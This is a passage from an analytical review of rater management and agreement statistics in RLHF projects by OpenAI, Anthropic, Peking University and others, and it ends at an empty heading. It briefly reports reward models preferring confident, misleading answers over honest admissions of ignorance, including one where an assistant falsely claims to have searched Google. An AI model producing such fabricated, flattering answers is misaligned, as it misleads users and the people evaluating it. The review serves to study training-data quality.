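OpenAI used similar groups of raters for several other models. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to summarize whole books. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained one to answer questions by searching the web. The 2022 project led by Ouyang covered general instructions from OpenAI's customers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. The table lists the contact each team describes and the agreement it reports. A dash means the team gives no figure in describing its ratings.

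| Project | Where raters came from | Contact with researchers | Researcher–rater agreement | Inter-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | Chat room, office hours, occasional video calls | 73% (77% on one subset) | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues, books | Many of the 2020 raters | Slack | – | Nearly 80% |
| Nakano and colleagues, web answers | Upwork, Surge AI | Checked trial work, three surveys | 74% | 73% |
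| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | Upwork, Scale AI | Chat room | – | 72.6% (77.3% in a separate group) |
| Saunders and colleagues, critiques | Contractors hired by OpenAI | Slack | – | – |

The two studies used different tasks and different ways of counting agreement. Stiennon and colleagues excluded ties, whereas Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person chose a winner and the other called the comparison a tie.

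#### Books

In the book project, the model summarized short sections of a novel, then summarized those summaries, and continued until it had covered the whole book. Few raters would guess the rule for judging these summaries, which was to compare each one only with the text the model had worked from, even if that text was itself a faulty summary. For example, when someone in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the main character's hand for a dance, the model wrote that they were asking for her hand in marriage. A rater judging the summary built from that one had to accept the proposal as fact, even if she knew the novel.

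The researchers added another rule only after seeing what raters rewarded. In the 2020 project, the trained models had learned to write longer summaries, and the extra length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over one trained only on human examples. For book summaries, Wu and colleagues therefore asked raters to imagine that each summary had a word budget equal to its own length, and to choose the one that used its budget better.

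The researchers often communicated with raters on Slack, and feedback went in both directions. A second rater frequently commented in detail on the first rater's work, and the first could respond. This review takes less of the researchers' time, but two raters with the same misunderstanding could easily approve each other's mistakes.

Raters also knew things that the researchers did not. For the final evaluation, two raters read each of 40 new books, which took more than 12 hours per book on average. They reported that the model often confused characters, struggled with flashbacks and missed the point of some books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. A rater who knew the *Hunger Games* series noticed that the summary of its prequel included characters who appear only in the later books. The researchers would have known from scores alone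 that these summaries were poor, but they would have had to read the books to find out why.

The raters could have sent such reports through a comment field or a vendor's manager, but a direct channel lets a researcher ask a follow-up question while the rater still remembers the book.

#### General instructions

The tasks in Ouyang and colleagues' project ranged from writing stories to classifying text, and some touched on sensitive subjects. The researchers chose raters with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several outputs, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on both. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, looking for a score of about 6. The researchers wanted a varied group but could not legally hire people by demographic category, so they asked candidates to list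 the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech.

The researchers changed their priorities partway through, telling raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asked for a confident answer to a question that had no clear one, a rater who had learned to reward that answer while producing training data would later have to mark it down. The written instructions covered the change and gave guidance for difficult trade-offs, but Ouyang and colleagues still asked raters to use their best judgment.

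Nineteen raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, which gives some idea of how raters felt about the arrangement. According to Ouyang and colleagues, they appreciated how helpful the researchers were and how much they communicated. None of the five statements that raters scored was about communication, so this praise probably came from written comments, and there is no count of how many people offered it. All 19 agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. The chat room may have helped, or the instructions may have been good enough that few people needed it.

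The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% (±1.5) of the time. A separate group, hired from the same sources but without the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% (±1.3) of the time. This counts against the idea that careful selection produces high agreement, but the separate group produced no training data, so its members may have judged outputs that were easier to tell apart. Neither figure measures agreement between the raters and the researchers.

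Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their raters shared a standard. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time, and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. The models had therefore mostly learned preferences that the raters shared. Those preferences could have come from the researchers' answers in the chat room, from the written instructions, or from views that most people would have brought to the task anyway.

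#### Answers from the web

Nakano and colleagues put more effort into the question they asked raters. Judging whether an answer is true can take hours of research, so they asked raters to judge only whether each claim was common knowledge or had support from a reliable source. For each answer, raters assessed how trustworthy the sources were and could mark how well those sources supported each claim. They then compared the two answers on several points before choosing the better one overall. The researchers used only the overall choice in training. The other steps were meant to make the comparison less ambiguous, much like the 14 categories of harm in the BeaverTails project.

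Raters still had to judge which sources to trust, and Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their own rules on this involved difficult decisions that others might dispute. Raters also had to weigh unsupported claims against how well the answer addressed the question. A comparison took about ten minutes on average.

Ten contractors from Upwork provided about 25% of the data, and 46 from Surge AI provided about 75%. The researchers gave them a video and detailed written instructions, then checked their work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours. The researchers also did about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same comparisons. The final agreement rates were 74% between researchers and raters and 73% between raters.

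The top five contractors provided about half the data, or roughly 500 hours of work each, based on the average time per task. A misunderstanding by one of them could therefore have affected a large part of the dataset, and a short conversation could have corrected it.

Yet *WebGPT* mentions no chat room, office hours or other live channel for questions. The team may have reached 74% with training, structured questions and checks alone. Or it may have used a chat room without thinking it worth reporting, since Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, two researchers from the 2020 summarization project, advised on *WebGPT*. The project is therefore weak evidence both for direct contact and for doing without it.

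Nakano and colleagues sent three surveys, one about writing example answers and two about comparisons, to every rater who had completed at least 32 tasks. They asked about pay, enjoyment, what would make the work easier, and whether raters had found any shortcuts. The question about shortcuts was a good one. If OpenAI's raters in 2019 favored copied sentences because they were quick to check, some might have admitted it if asked. But surveys are slow, and raters can answer only the questions researchers think to include.

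#### Critiques

Saunders and colleagues used Slack to send their raters instructions, collect feedback and discuss tasks. The raters wrote critiques of summaries and judged critiques written by the model. They graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, and these categories needed explanation because each level was meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. The researchers revised the rating website several times and dropped some questions. They generally gave 5% of tasks to ten raters each to check agreement.

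The main experiment in "Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" shows a limit of direct contact. Raters found about 50% more flaws in a summary when the model suggested possible ones than without help, and most of the additional flaws came from the model's suggestions. These raters knew what counted as a flaw and could ask researchers about the task, but they still missed many flaws in a long text. A chat room can clear up a misunderstanding about what to look for, but it helps much less when a rater understands the task and overlooks an error.

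### Keeping a record of the answers

None of the five teams mentions a formal question queue in describing how they collected ratings. Some answers reached everyone in writing. Stiennon and colleagues added early questions to their FAQ, and Ouyang and colleagues amended instructions that raters found confusing. But neither team describes keeping a list of every question and its answer that stayed available.

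Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, an undated guide for the company's customers, warns against leaving clarifications in a Slack channel, because new raters struggle to catch up. Mercor most often sees projects use a shared spreadsheet called a "clarification tracker". Raters add their questions, directly or through a form, and representatives of the vendor and the customer discuss them and reply. The tracker is a direct channel only if the customer's representative is a researcher. Raters may also wait longer for an answer than they would in a chat room.

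OpenAI's teams may have had less need for a tracker because their raters stayed. Stiennon and colleagues kept good raters for the whole project, and many of these raters later worked on the book summaries. People who had followed the earlier discussions could remember the answers and pass them on. On a project where hundreds of people join and leave within weeks, an answer posted in chat is of little use to raters who start after it was posted.

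More recent projects have also used direct contact. In 2025, the PLLuM team had its own researchers and specialists do part of the rating. In 2026, the TukaBench team combined Slack channels with an FAQ, so annotators who missed a conversation could still find answers to common questions.

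## The case for keeping researchers at a distance

OpenAI's researchers taught raters to judge as they did and treated agreement as a sign that the ratings were good. But high agreement may show only that the teaching worked. Once raters can predict what the researchers would choose, their ratings reveal little about what anyone else wants.

Suppose 60% of readers would prefer the summary that corrects the tenant's "two weeks" to "four weeks", while the researchers prefer the one that keeps her figure. Raters who don't know the researchers' view split the same way readers do. On cases like this they agree with the researchers 40% of the time and with each other 52% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the corrected summary about 0.4 points higher. A researcher then posts in the chat room that summaries should keep the writer's figures, and from then on all the raters choose the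 summary that does. Both agreement rates rise to 100%, but the finished model gives most readers the summary they like less.

Whether the researcher's message did any harm depends on the purpose of the ratings. The message corrected a misunderstanding if the developer had already decided that summaries must stick to the post, but if the developer wanted to find out what readers like, it made the ratings useless as evidence of that.

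### Applying a standard or recording an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call annotation "prescriptive" when raters apply a belief set out in guidelines, and "descriptive" when they report their own beliefs. A social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while someone studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general, but warn that a project that doesn't choose between them gets data that serve neither purpose well.

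In one experiment, researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
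| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement without any conversation with researchers. The group that gave personal opinions plainly did not share a view of hate speech, so the guidelines created agreement rather than revealing a shared view. The short definition made almost no difference, probably because people who receive a vague standard fall back on their own opinions. A researcher who answers questions about a vague standard could create agreement just as the detailed guidelines did.

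Röttger and colleagues point out that outsiders can read a prescriptive guideline and object to the belief it encodes. Outsiders can't do this with a ruling that a researcher gave in a private chat, unless someone adds it to the published instructions.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* adds a philosophical argument about when researchers may overrule raters. If raters are an extension of the researchers, their job is to answer as the researchers would, and the researchers can discard any rating they think is wrong. But raters may also provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes, and it is irrational for researchers to ignore that evidence whenever they disagree with it. A developer could also give a representative group of people the authority to settle a question, and then the group's decision counts even if the researchers would have decided differently.

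Testing raters against the researchers' own answers makes sense only when raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgment. Even agreement among raters is a poor check when the aim is to survey a population, because the survey may need to record disagreement. The paper recommends splitting a rating task into separate questions and treating each according to its purpose. For example, raters could ask researchers how to apply a rule about weapons, then give their own opinion of an answer's tone without guidance.

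### Anthropic's assistant project of 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at the AI developer Anthropic that gave raters much more discretion than OpenAI's projects did. The researchers wanted to test their training methods rather than define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let raters interpret the words as they saw fit.

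Raters held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn, the model offered two responses, and the rater picked one before continuing. In one version of the task, raters asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. The project collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red teaming comparisons.

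The researchers recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who held its "Masters" qualification. They reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that good writers would also judge well, and they found writing easier to check than ratings. They vetted workers from Upwork in a similar way.

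The researchers did not remove raters for disagreeing with them. They hoped that a large, varied set of ratings would be worth as much as a smaller set checked more intensively. When they later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 items, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correcting for chance. The researchers called this agreement poor, but they suspected that the sample was unusually hard because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

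Filtering raters by agreement might have made the data worse. When the researchers tried having raters review each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Choosing between responses became harder as conversations became more sophisticated. A strict agreement test could therefore have removed some of the most useful contributors and encouraged the rest to stick to easy subjects.

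#### What the trained models achieved

The models still learned much of what the researchers wanted despite the low agreement. Anthropic had earlier written comparisons to test whether a model could recognize helpful, honest and harmless answers. The reward model trained on the raters' choices got 86% of these comparisons right, while another research group had reported an average of 75% for people. On the 320 items, the largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, probably because many of the raters' quirks averaged out in training.

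Raters preferred the finished assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned that this might not hold for real-world tasks. Training also improved the larger models' results on a test of truthfulness and on most standard language tests. The truthfulness test is the more useful evidence here, because the comparison with writers shows only that the assistant pleased people like those who had trained it.

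The reward model's worst mistakes show what can go wrong when raters rely on their own impressions. On three of Anthropic's test comparisons, it confidently preferred a thorough but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In one, a user asks how US presidential elections work, and the assistant in the strongly preferred answer claims to have searched Google, then gives the wrong number of electors. Similarly, raters often preferred responses with broken web links, probably because they took the links as a sign of quality and did not click on them.

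#### How much contact there was

The researchers had more contact with workers than this account suggests. In their main text, Bai and colleagues say they used Slack and email to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems. In an appendix, they add that they communicated every day on Slack with about 30 selected workers, announcing tasks, giving guidance and discussing difficult cases. A larger group of Mechanical Turk workers, who mainly did red teaming, worked on a less regular schedule.

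The researchers also defined helpfulness more closely than their stated approach implies. Raters worked out for themselves what made an answer useful, but Anthropic told them a good deal about honesty. In expanded instructions, the researchers told raters never to reward the model for making up a flight price, and to be suspicious of any web link because the model could not use the internet. Partway through, they sent the selected workers a list of things to try, such as asking whether the model had a family and encouraging it to admit that it was an AI.

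The project is therefore good evidence that developers can train a capable assistant with loose definitions and no agreement filter, but it cannot show what would have happened if raters had never spoken to the researchers. Raters and researchers also agreed 63% of the time despite daily contact, so a chat room does not guarantee that raters will judge as researchers do.

The raters were also not a fair sample of the public. Of the 28 selected workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. Researchers who keep their distance may avoid influencing the raters' opinions, but that does not make those opinions representative.

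### Whose preferences the model learns

Ouyang and colleagues discussed this problem in their account of OpenAI's 2022 project. Their raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers also influenced the model, and so did OpenAI's customers, through the prompts they submitted. The customers weren't typical either, because for most of the project OpenAI selected them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the group favored people in those employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

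They also acknowledged a drawback of close contact. They had kept the team small partly to make communication easier, but a small group cannot represent everyone the model will affect. They suggested that following the average rater's preferences might be wrong in some cases, such as when a text could harm a minority whose members ought to have more say.

A separate group of raters, who had produced no training data, judged the results as a partial check. They preferred the new models to the original GPT-3 about as strongly as the training raters did. This makes it less likely that the models had only learned the habits of one group, but the separate raters came from the same companies and may have been much like the training raters.

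Dai and colleagues at Peking University set their pass mark at 90% partly because aiming for complete agreement might bring in the researchers' own biases, but this left raters little room to disagree. If most raters held a view that the researchers rejected, and it affected a fifth of the ratings in a batch, the batch would almost certainly fail, however sincere the raters were. The researchers had also found in early consultations that raters struggled to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, a division that Dai and colleagues call artificial. They wrote two guides to bring the raters' understanding closer to their own, so the finished rankings reflect a distinction that raters had to learn.

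#### Fresh raters and minimal instructions

Nakano and colleagues worried that the detailed criteria followed by the raters who trained their web-searching model might not match what ordinary users cared about. To compare the model's answers with the most popular answers on Reddit, they therefore hired new contractors who had never seen those criteria. They also removed the model's citations, because Reddit answers seldom have any.

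The new instructions asked which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful overall to the person who asked. The new raters preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. In a separate comparison under the detailed criteria, raters preferred the model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browsing tool. The model's answers were compared with different answers in each case, so the gap between 69% and 56% does not measure the effect of the instructions.

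Nakano and colleagues put more trust in the comparison with detailed instructions. Without such instructions, the researchers could not tell why raters had chosen one answer over another, and without references, raters found it hard to check facts. The model's style also differed from that of Reddit users, which could have let raters identify its answers.

Even the minimal instructions contained several rulings on unclear cases. For example, raters were to count an answer as accurate if it had been true at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama was an acceptable answer to a question about the current US president. Nobody can answer some questions consistently without a ruling, and researchers who keep their distance must make those rulings in advance.

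#### Asking for personal opinions

For the more recent *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers tried to record disagreement on a larger scale by collecting preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data labeling platform. The instructions told participants to rely only on their own opinions and values, and not to be influenced by news or social media. Using a vendor suits this kind of project because the researchers have no standard of their own to teach the raters.

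Even with instructions like these, people may not report what they personally like. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will train an AI system, because they want to teach it good norms. A rater who enjoys a rude joke might mark it down for this reason without ever hearing from a researcher.

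### When a rating is not a preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic problem with the case for distance. Protecting raters' preferences from researchers is worthwhile only if those preferences exist. Decades of survey research have found that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can alter their answers.

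Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two public datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In one, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, a rater scored two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, both for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The rater gave one the maximum score for harmfulness and the other a zero.

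The first dataset contained 44 cases in which one person had given exactly the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. The paper classifies 25 of these as having no real preference behind them. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, this proportion does not show how common the problem is among ratings in general. The paper also accepts that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

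Inconsistency did not fully average out, however. In the second dataset, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the other half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Nobody has shown that a model trained on the filtered ratings would be better, and OpenAI gained nothing in 2020 from removing raters who often disagreed with the researchers.

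*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the criteria vague on purpose, especially with experts, and expect the reward model to learn what the experts value. But experts also take shortcuts when judging citations, and the model can learn those too. OpenAI's raters may have taken a similar shortcut in 2019 when they rewarded copied sentences.

#### Explaining the question without giving the answer

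Contact could help with these problems if researchers explained what they were asking without revealing which output they preferred. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, among other methods, interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. The researcher mostly listens in such an interview, and the rater need not learn which output the researcher prefers.

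Explaining a question is hard to separate from influencing the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare short routes through a game in which a vehicle earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They trained some participants to compare the points earned along each route, and others to compare how close each route came to the best possible decisions. Both groups largely followed their training. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted people's choices in some versions of the experiment.

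The researchers regard this training as a way to improve the data, because it brings people's choices closer to what the learning algorithm assumes. They set the value of every coin in the game, so they knew the training had changed how people expressed a preference and not what was worth having. There is no such list of correct values for a chatbot's answers. Researchers who train raters to judge helpfulness may be clarifying the raters' preferences or replacing them, and they cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

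One recent project tried to limit this risk. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people compared long research reports after a calibration exercise meant to give them a common understanding of four criteria without imposing a single "correct" taste. They explained each choice in one to three sentences, which the researchers used for quality control but not for training. If a rater wrote that one report was better because it had more citations, the researchers could spot a possible shortcut without telling anyone which report to prefer.

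## Does contact raise agreement? Comparisons between projects

If contact with researchers helps raters judge as intended, raters who share a chat room with researchers should agree with them more often than raters who deal only with a vendor. The table below offers a rough test by comparing published projects. It corrects agreement rates for chance because some raters chose between two outputs and others among four.

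This comparison includes two recent datasets alongside projects from earlier sections. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that handle ride bookings, recruited interns and employees whose normal duties included annotation. Two of them judged which of two attempts at a booking was more efficient. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset for training reward models on several kinds of media, had a small group of PhD students choose between outputs according to written criteria.

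Raw percentages appear in parentheses, and a dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Project | Choice | Chance level | Contact with researchers | Researcher–rater | Inter-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Reddit summaries | Best of four | 25% | Through Scale AI | 0.17 (38%) | 0.28 (46%) |
| Same project, happy continuations | Best of four | 25% | Through Scale AI | 0.25 (44%) | 0.17 (38%) |
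| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two, ties left out | 50% | Chat room, office hours, calls | 0.46 (73%); 0.54 (77%) on one subset | 0.44 (72%) |
| Wu and colleagues | Better of two | 50% | Slack | – | Just under 0.60 (nearly 80%) |
| Nakano and colleagues | Better of two, ties count half | About 50% | Checks on trial work, surveys | 0.48 (74%) | 0.46 (73%) |
| OpenAI's 2022 instruction project, training raters | Ranking, counted in pairs | 50% | Chat room | – | 0.45 (72.6%) |
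| Same project, separate raters | Ranking, counted in pairs | 50% | Unclear | – | 0.55 (77.3%) |
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two | 50% | Daily Slack contact with selected raters | 0.26 (63%) | – |
| Ji and colleagues | Ranking, counted in pairs | 50% | Vendor passed on questions almost daily | – | 0.25 and 0.22 (62% and 61%) |
| Dai and colleagues | Ranking, counted in pairs | 50% | Vendor passed on questions in frequent meetings | – | 0.38 and 0.34 (69% and 67%) |
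| Wang and colleagues | Six-point scale | Varies | Through vendors' staff | – | 0.89, after filtering |
| *Omni-Reward* | Preferred output | Varies | PhD students as raters | – | 0.70 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Better of two | 50% | Calibration exercise | – | 0.43 (71.4%) |
| *RideWay* | Better of two, or a tie | About 37% | In-house annotators | – | 0.66 (78.3%) |

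Only four of these projects report a figure for agreement between researchers and raters. Agreement was 0.17 and 0.25 for OpenAI's 2019 raters, who had no direct channel, and 0.46 or higher for its 2020 raters, who had a chat room. Anthropic's raters had daily contact on Slack, but their agreement was only 0.26.

The inter-rater figures are no easier to interpret. Projects with a chat room or Slack score higher than those in which a vendor passed questions on, but NVIDIA's vendor-managed dataset has the highest score. Some figures are also imprecise, such as RideWay's, which comes from 23 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.14.

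Subject matter can also change the score substantially. The 16 people who compared research reports had the same preparation for every subject, yet their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.35 on the arts to 0.50 on law and regulation. We can therefore infer little about how raters asked questions from a difference of about 0.1 between two projects.

### The same kind of task in 2019 and 2020

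OpenAI's two summarization projects make the best comparison, because both used Reddit posts and several researchers worked on both. In 2019, agreement was 0.17 between a researcher and a rater and 0.48 between two researchers. In 2020, on the subset with the most researcher judgments, the figures were 0.54 and 0.46, respectively.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise in agreement. The standard error is about 0.07 for the 2019 figure and 0.04 for the 2020 one. A less favorable comparison would use 0.28 for 2019, from the figure in the paper's main text, and 0.46 for 2020, from the whole training set. Agreement still rises in that comparison, but only by about twice the standard error.

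The change from four outputs to two could account for some of the rise, even after the correction. Two raters who can tell two decent summaries from two poor ones, but otherwise guess, get a corrected score of 0.33 when they pick the best of the four. If they compare every possible pair instead, they agree on all four pairs that contain one decent and one poor summary and, on average, on one of the other two. That is 83% agreement, or 0.67 after correction, so their score doubles even though their opinions haven't changed.

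The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose one of two people calls a tie on a fifth of comparisons, and they agree on 80% of the rest. Leaving out the ties, as Stiennon and colleagues did, gives 80%. Counting each tie as half an agreement, as Nakano and colleagues did, gives 74%.

If the new format was easier, it should have raised agreement between researchers too, but that score hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. The raters therefore probably did move closer to the researchers, unless the new format helped raters more.

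### What else OpenAI changed

The chat room was one of many changes between the two projects.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting ratings | Live during training for the main summary models | In batches |
| Preparing raters | Instructions and about 100 examples, given to Scale AI | Paid training, with feedback on some choices |
| Weak raters | Scale AI removed freelancers who failed its benchmarks | OpenAI dismissed the lowest performers |
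| Rating tool | Scale AI's system | A purpose-built website |
| Outputs in the agreement check | From a model with no training on summaries | From a model trained on human-written summaries |
| Ties | Raters had to pick one output | Left out of the calculation |
| Questions | No direct channel | Chat room, office hours, video calls |

Several of these changes could have raised agreement on their own. In 2019, OpenAI had expected to need live collection, so Scale AI had to return ratings quickly even for experiments that did not collect them live. The 2020 raters had more time, and writing their naive interpretations first may have made their choices more consistent.

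The quality of the outputs changed too. When the 2019 researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from the model with no summary training, they found only 6 accurate. At that rate, about two in five sets of four would contain no accurate summary. In those sets, raters told to reject inaccurate summaries had to decide which fault was least bad, with little help from the guidelines. In 2020, the researchers also limited the posts to Reddit forums that the general public could understand. This would have helped raters more than it helped researchers who already knew the site.

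Neither paper isolates the effect of the chat room. OpenAI could have tested it by giving only half of its 2020 raters access and keeping everything else the same. Without such a test, the comparison supports closer management as a whole, and the chat room may have contributed a lot or a little.

### Looking for a shared misunderstanding

The agreement figures do offer a clue about the kind of error that disappeared. Suppose researchers and raters share one standard and differ only through independent slips. In a simple model, chance-corrected agreement between two people is then the product of two numbers, one for how reliably each person applies the standard. It follows that

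researcher–rater agreement = √(researcher–researcher agreement × inter-rater agreement)

If the actual figure is well below this, the raters probably share a standard that the researchers do not.

- For the 2019 summaries, the formula gives √(0.48 × 0.28) = 0.37, or 52% before correction. The actual figure was 38%.
- For the 2019 happy continuations, it gives √(0.49 × 0.17) = 0.29, or 47%. The actual figure was 44%.
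- For the 2020 summaries, it gives √(0.46 × 0.44) = 0.45, or about 72%. The actual figure was 73%.

Only the 2019 summaries fall far short, and on that task raters rewarded copying. The calculation relies on the 2019 paper's table, but the paper's main text implies that the table's two rows for raters are swapped. If they were, the shortfall would move to the happy continuations, where nobody reported a misunderstanding, which is a further reason to trust the table.

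By this measure, the shared misunderstanding was gone by 2020. Contact could have removed it, but so could better instructions, or summaries good enough that raters no longer needed to treat copying as a sign of accuracy.

### Discussed comparisons and new ones

The 95% agreement between researchers in the 2020 project covers only comparisons they had discussed, so it is not evidence that discussion raises agreement on new ones.

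*Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, had 29 professional annotators compare three answers at a time. Two annotators judged each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. As part of the procedure, they discussed any differences until they reached a consensus. Because the 90% was a condition for accepting the work, it is weak evidence of how often annotators would agree on a new prompt.

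Contradictions also remained in the Cheems ratings. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can satisfy all three choices. The researchers used an algorithm to turn the judgments into consistent rankings, and 20% to 22% of the human judgments conflicted with the result. The rate was 26% to 32% for the AI model GPT-4o.

A little evidence suggests that a discussion can improve later work. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five political science students divided citizens' contributions to a French public consultation into separate arguments. After a third of the work, the researchers met four of them to discuss difficulties and some of the texts on which two annotators had differed widely. After the meeting, the average disagreement about where one argument ended and the next began fell from 0.10 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 means identical divisions. The median fell from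 0.09 to 0.06.

The researchers credit the meeting with a great improvement, but the students had also gained practice by then, and no comparison group carried on without a meeting. Marking boundaries in a text is also different from choosing the better of two answers.

### Two results that count against contact

In OpenAI's 2022 instruction project, the separate group of raters agreed with each other more often than the training raters did, by almost five points. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real. If only the training raters could use the chat room, the group that agreed more had less contact.

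OpenAI describes the chat room as open to "labelers" in general but does not specify what access the separate group had.

The training raters also mostly ranked outputs from similar models, while the separate group helped to evaluate finished models against weaker ones. In the project's main evaluation, people preferred the largest trained model's outputs to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. Two people who independently pick the stronger model's output at that rate will agree on about 75% of comparisons (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). Easier comparisons could therefore account for the whole difference in agreement.

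In the BeaverTails project at Peking University, agreement in the researchers' checks rose by more than 20 points while a vendor managed the raters. Ji and colleagues credit much of the rise to their redesign of the questions. This complicates the argument for direct contact, because a clearer task brought much of the improvement one might have expected from a chat room.

Raters could still send the researchers questions through the vendor. They could also flag an answer if its safety label looked wrong, and the researchers then corrected the affected comparisons.

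### What extra ratings can fix

Taking the majority of several ratings mainly reduces random error, whereas a researcher's answer can correct a mistake that all the raters share.

In the 2020 summarization project, a single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time on comparisons with several ratings. If three raters make independent errors at that rate, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

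0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

The actual figure for the majority was 77%. A shared misunderstanding could explain the missing four points. Suppose all raters misread the guidelines in the same way on 20% of comparisons, and so disagree with the researchers there, but each matches the researchers 90% of the time on the rest. A single rater then matches the researchers on 72% of comparisons and a majority of three on 78%, close to OpenAI's result. Adding more raters could not raise the majority above 80%. If a researcher corrected the misreading for everyone, a single rater could match the researchers 90% of the time.

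But raters who shared a misreading this large would agree with each other on about 86% of comparisons. OpenAI's raters agreed on 72%, so the explanation doesn't fit.

Uneven difficulty fits the results better than equal difficulty. If each rater matches the researchers 94% of the time on half of the comparisons and guesses on the other half, the average is still 72%. Extra raters add almost nothing on the easy half and nothing where everyone is guessing, so the majority reaches only about 74%. The actual comparisons probably lay somewhere between this extreme and equal difficulty. Mistakes by the researchers would also lower the equal-difficulty prediction, to about 78% if they are as frequent as the raters' mistakes.

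There was therefore probably little shared misunderstanding left for the chat room to correct by the time OpenAI measured agreement, but the figures can't show how much there would have been without the chat room.

People will still waver when two answers are close in quality, even with contact and a clearer task. To avoid this problem, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested AI models only on comparisons where a participant had called one answer much better.

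### High agreement after filtering

Some of the highest figures in the table are high largely because researchers removed some of the data. NVIDIA, for example, kept only the three ratings closest to each other for each comparison. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would choose the same answer, so the three ratings kept would agree perfectly. NVIDIA's raters used a six-point scale and certainly did better than coin tosses, but the same selection raised their agreement score.

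Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering is one reason for the high agreement, along with strict recruitment and quality control. Agreement was 0.86 on the multilingual part, which Translated managed, and 0.89 to 0.90 on the parts Scale AI managed. The tasks also differed, so this small gap is weak evidence about either company.

*Omni-Reward* removed even more, dropping 23% of its samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific and another 15% because raters could not agree on the better output. If the reported agreement of 0.70 describes only the comparisons that remained, it overstates how often the students agreed at first. Removing vague criteria is a reasonable alternative to answering raters' questions about them, but it leaves the dataset with fewer of the cases where raters most needed help.

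### A project with little communication

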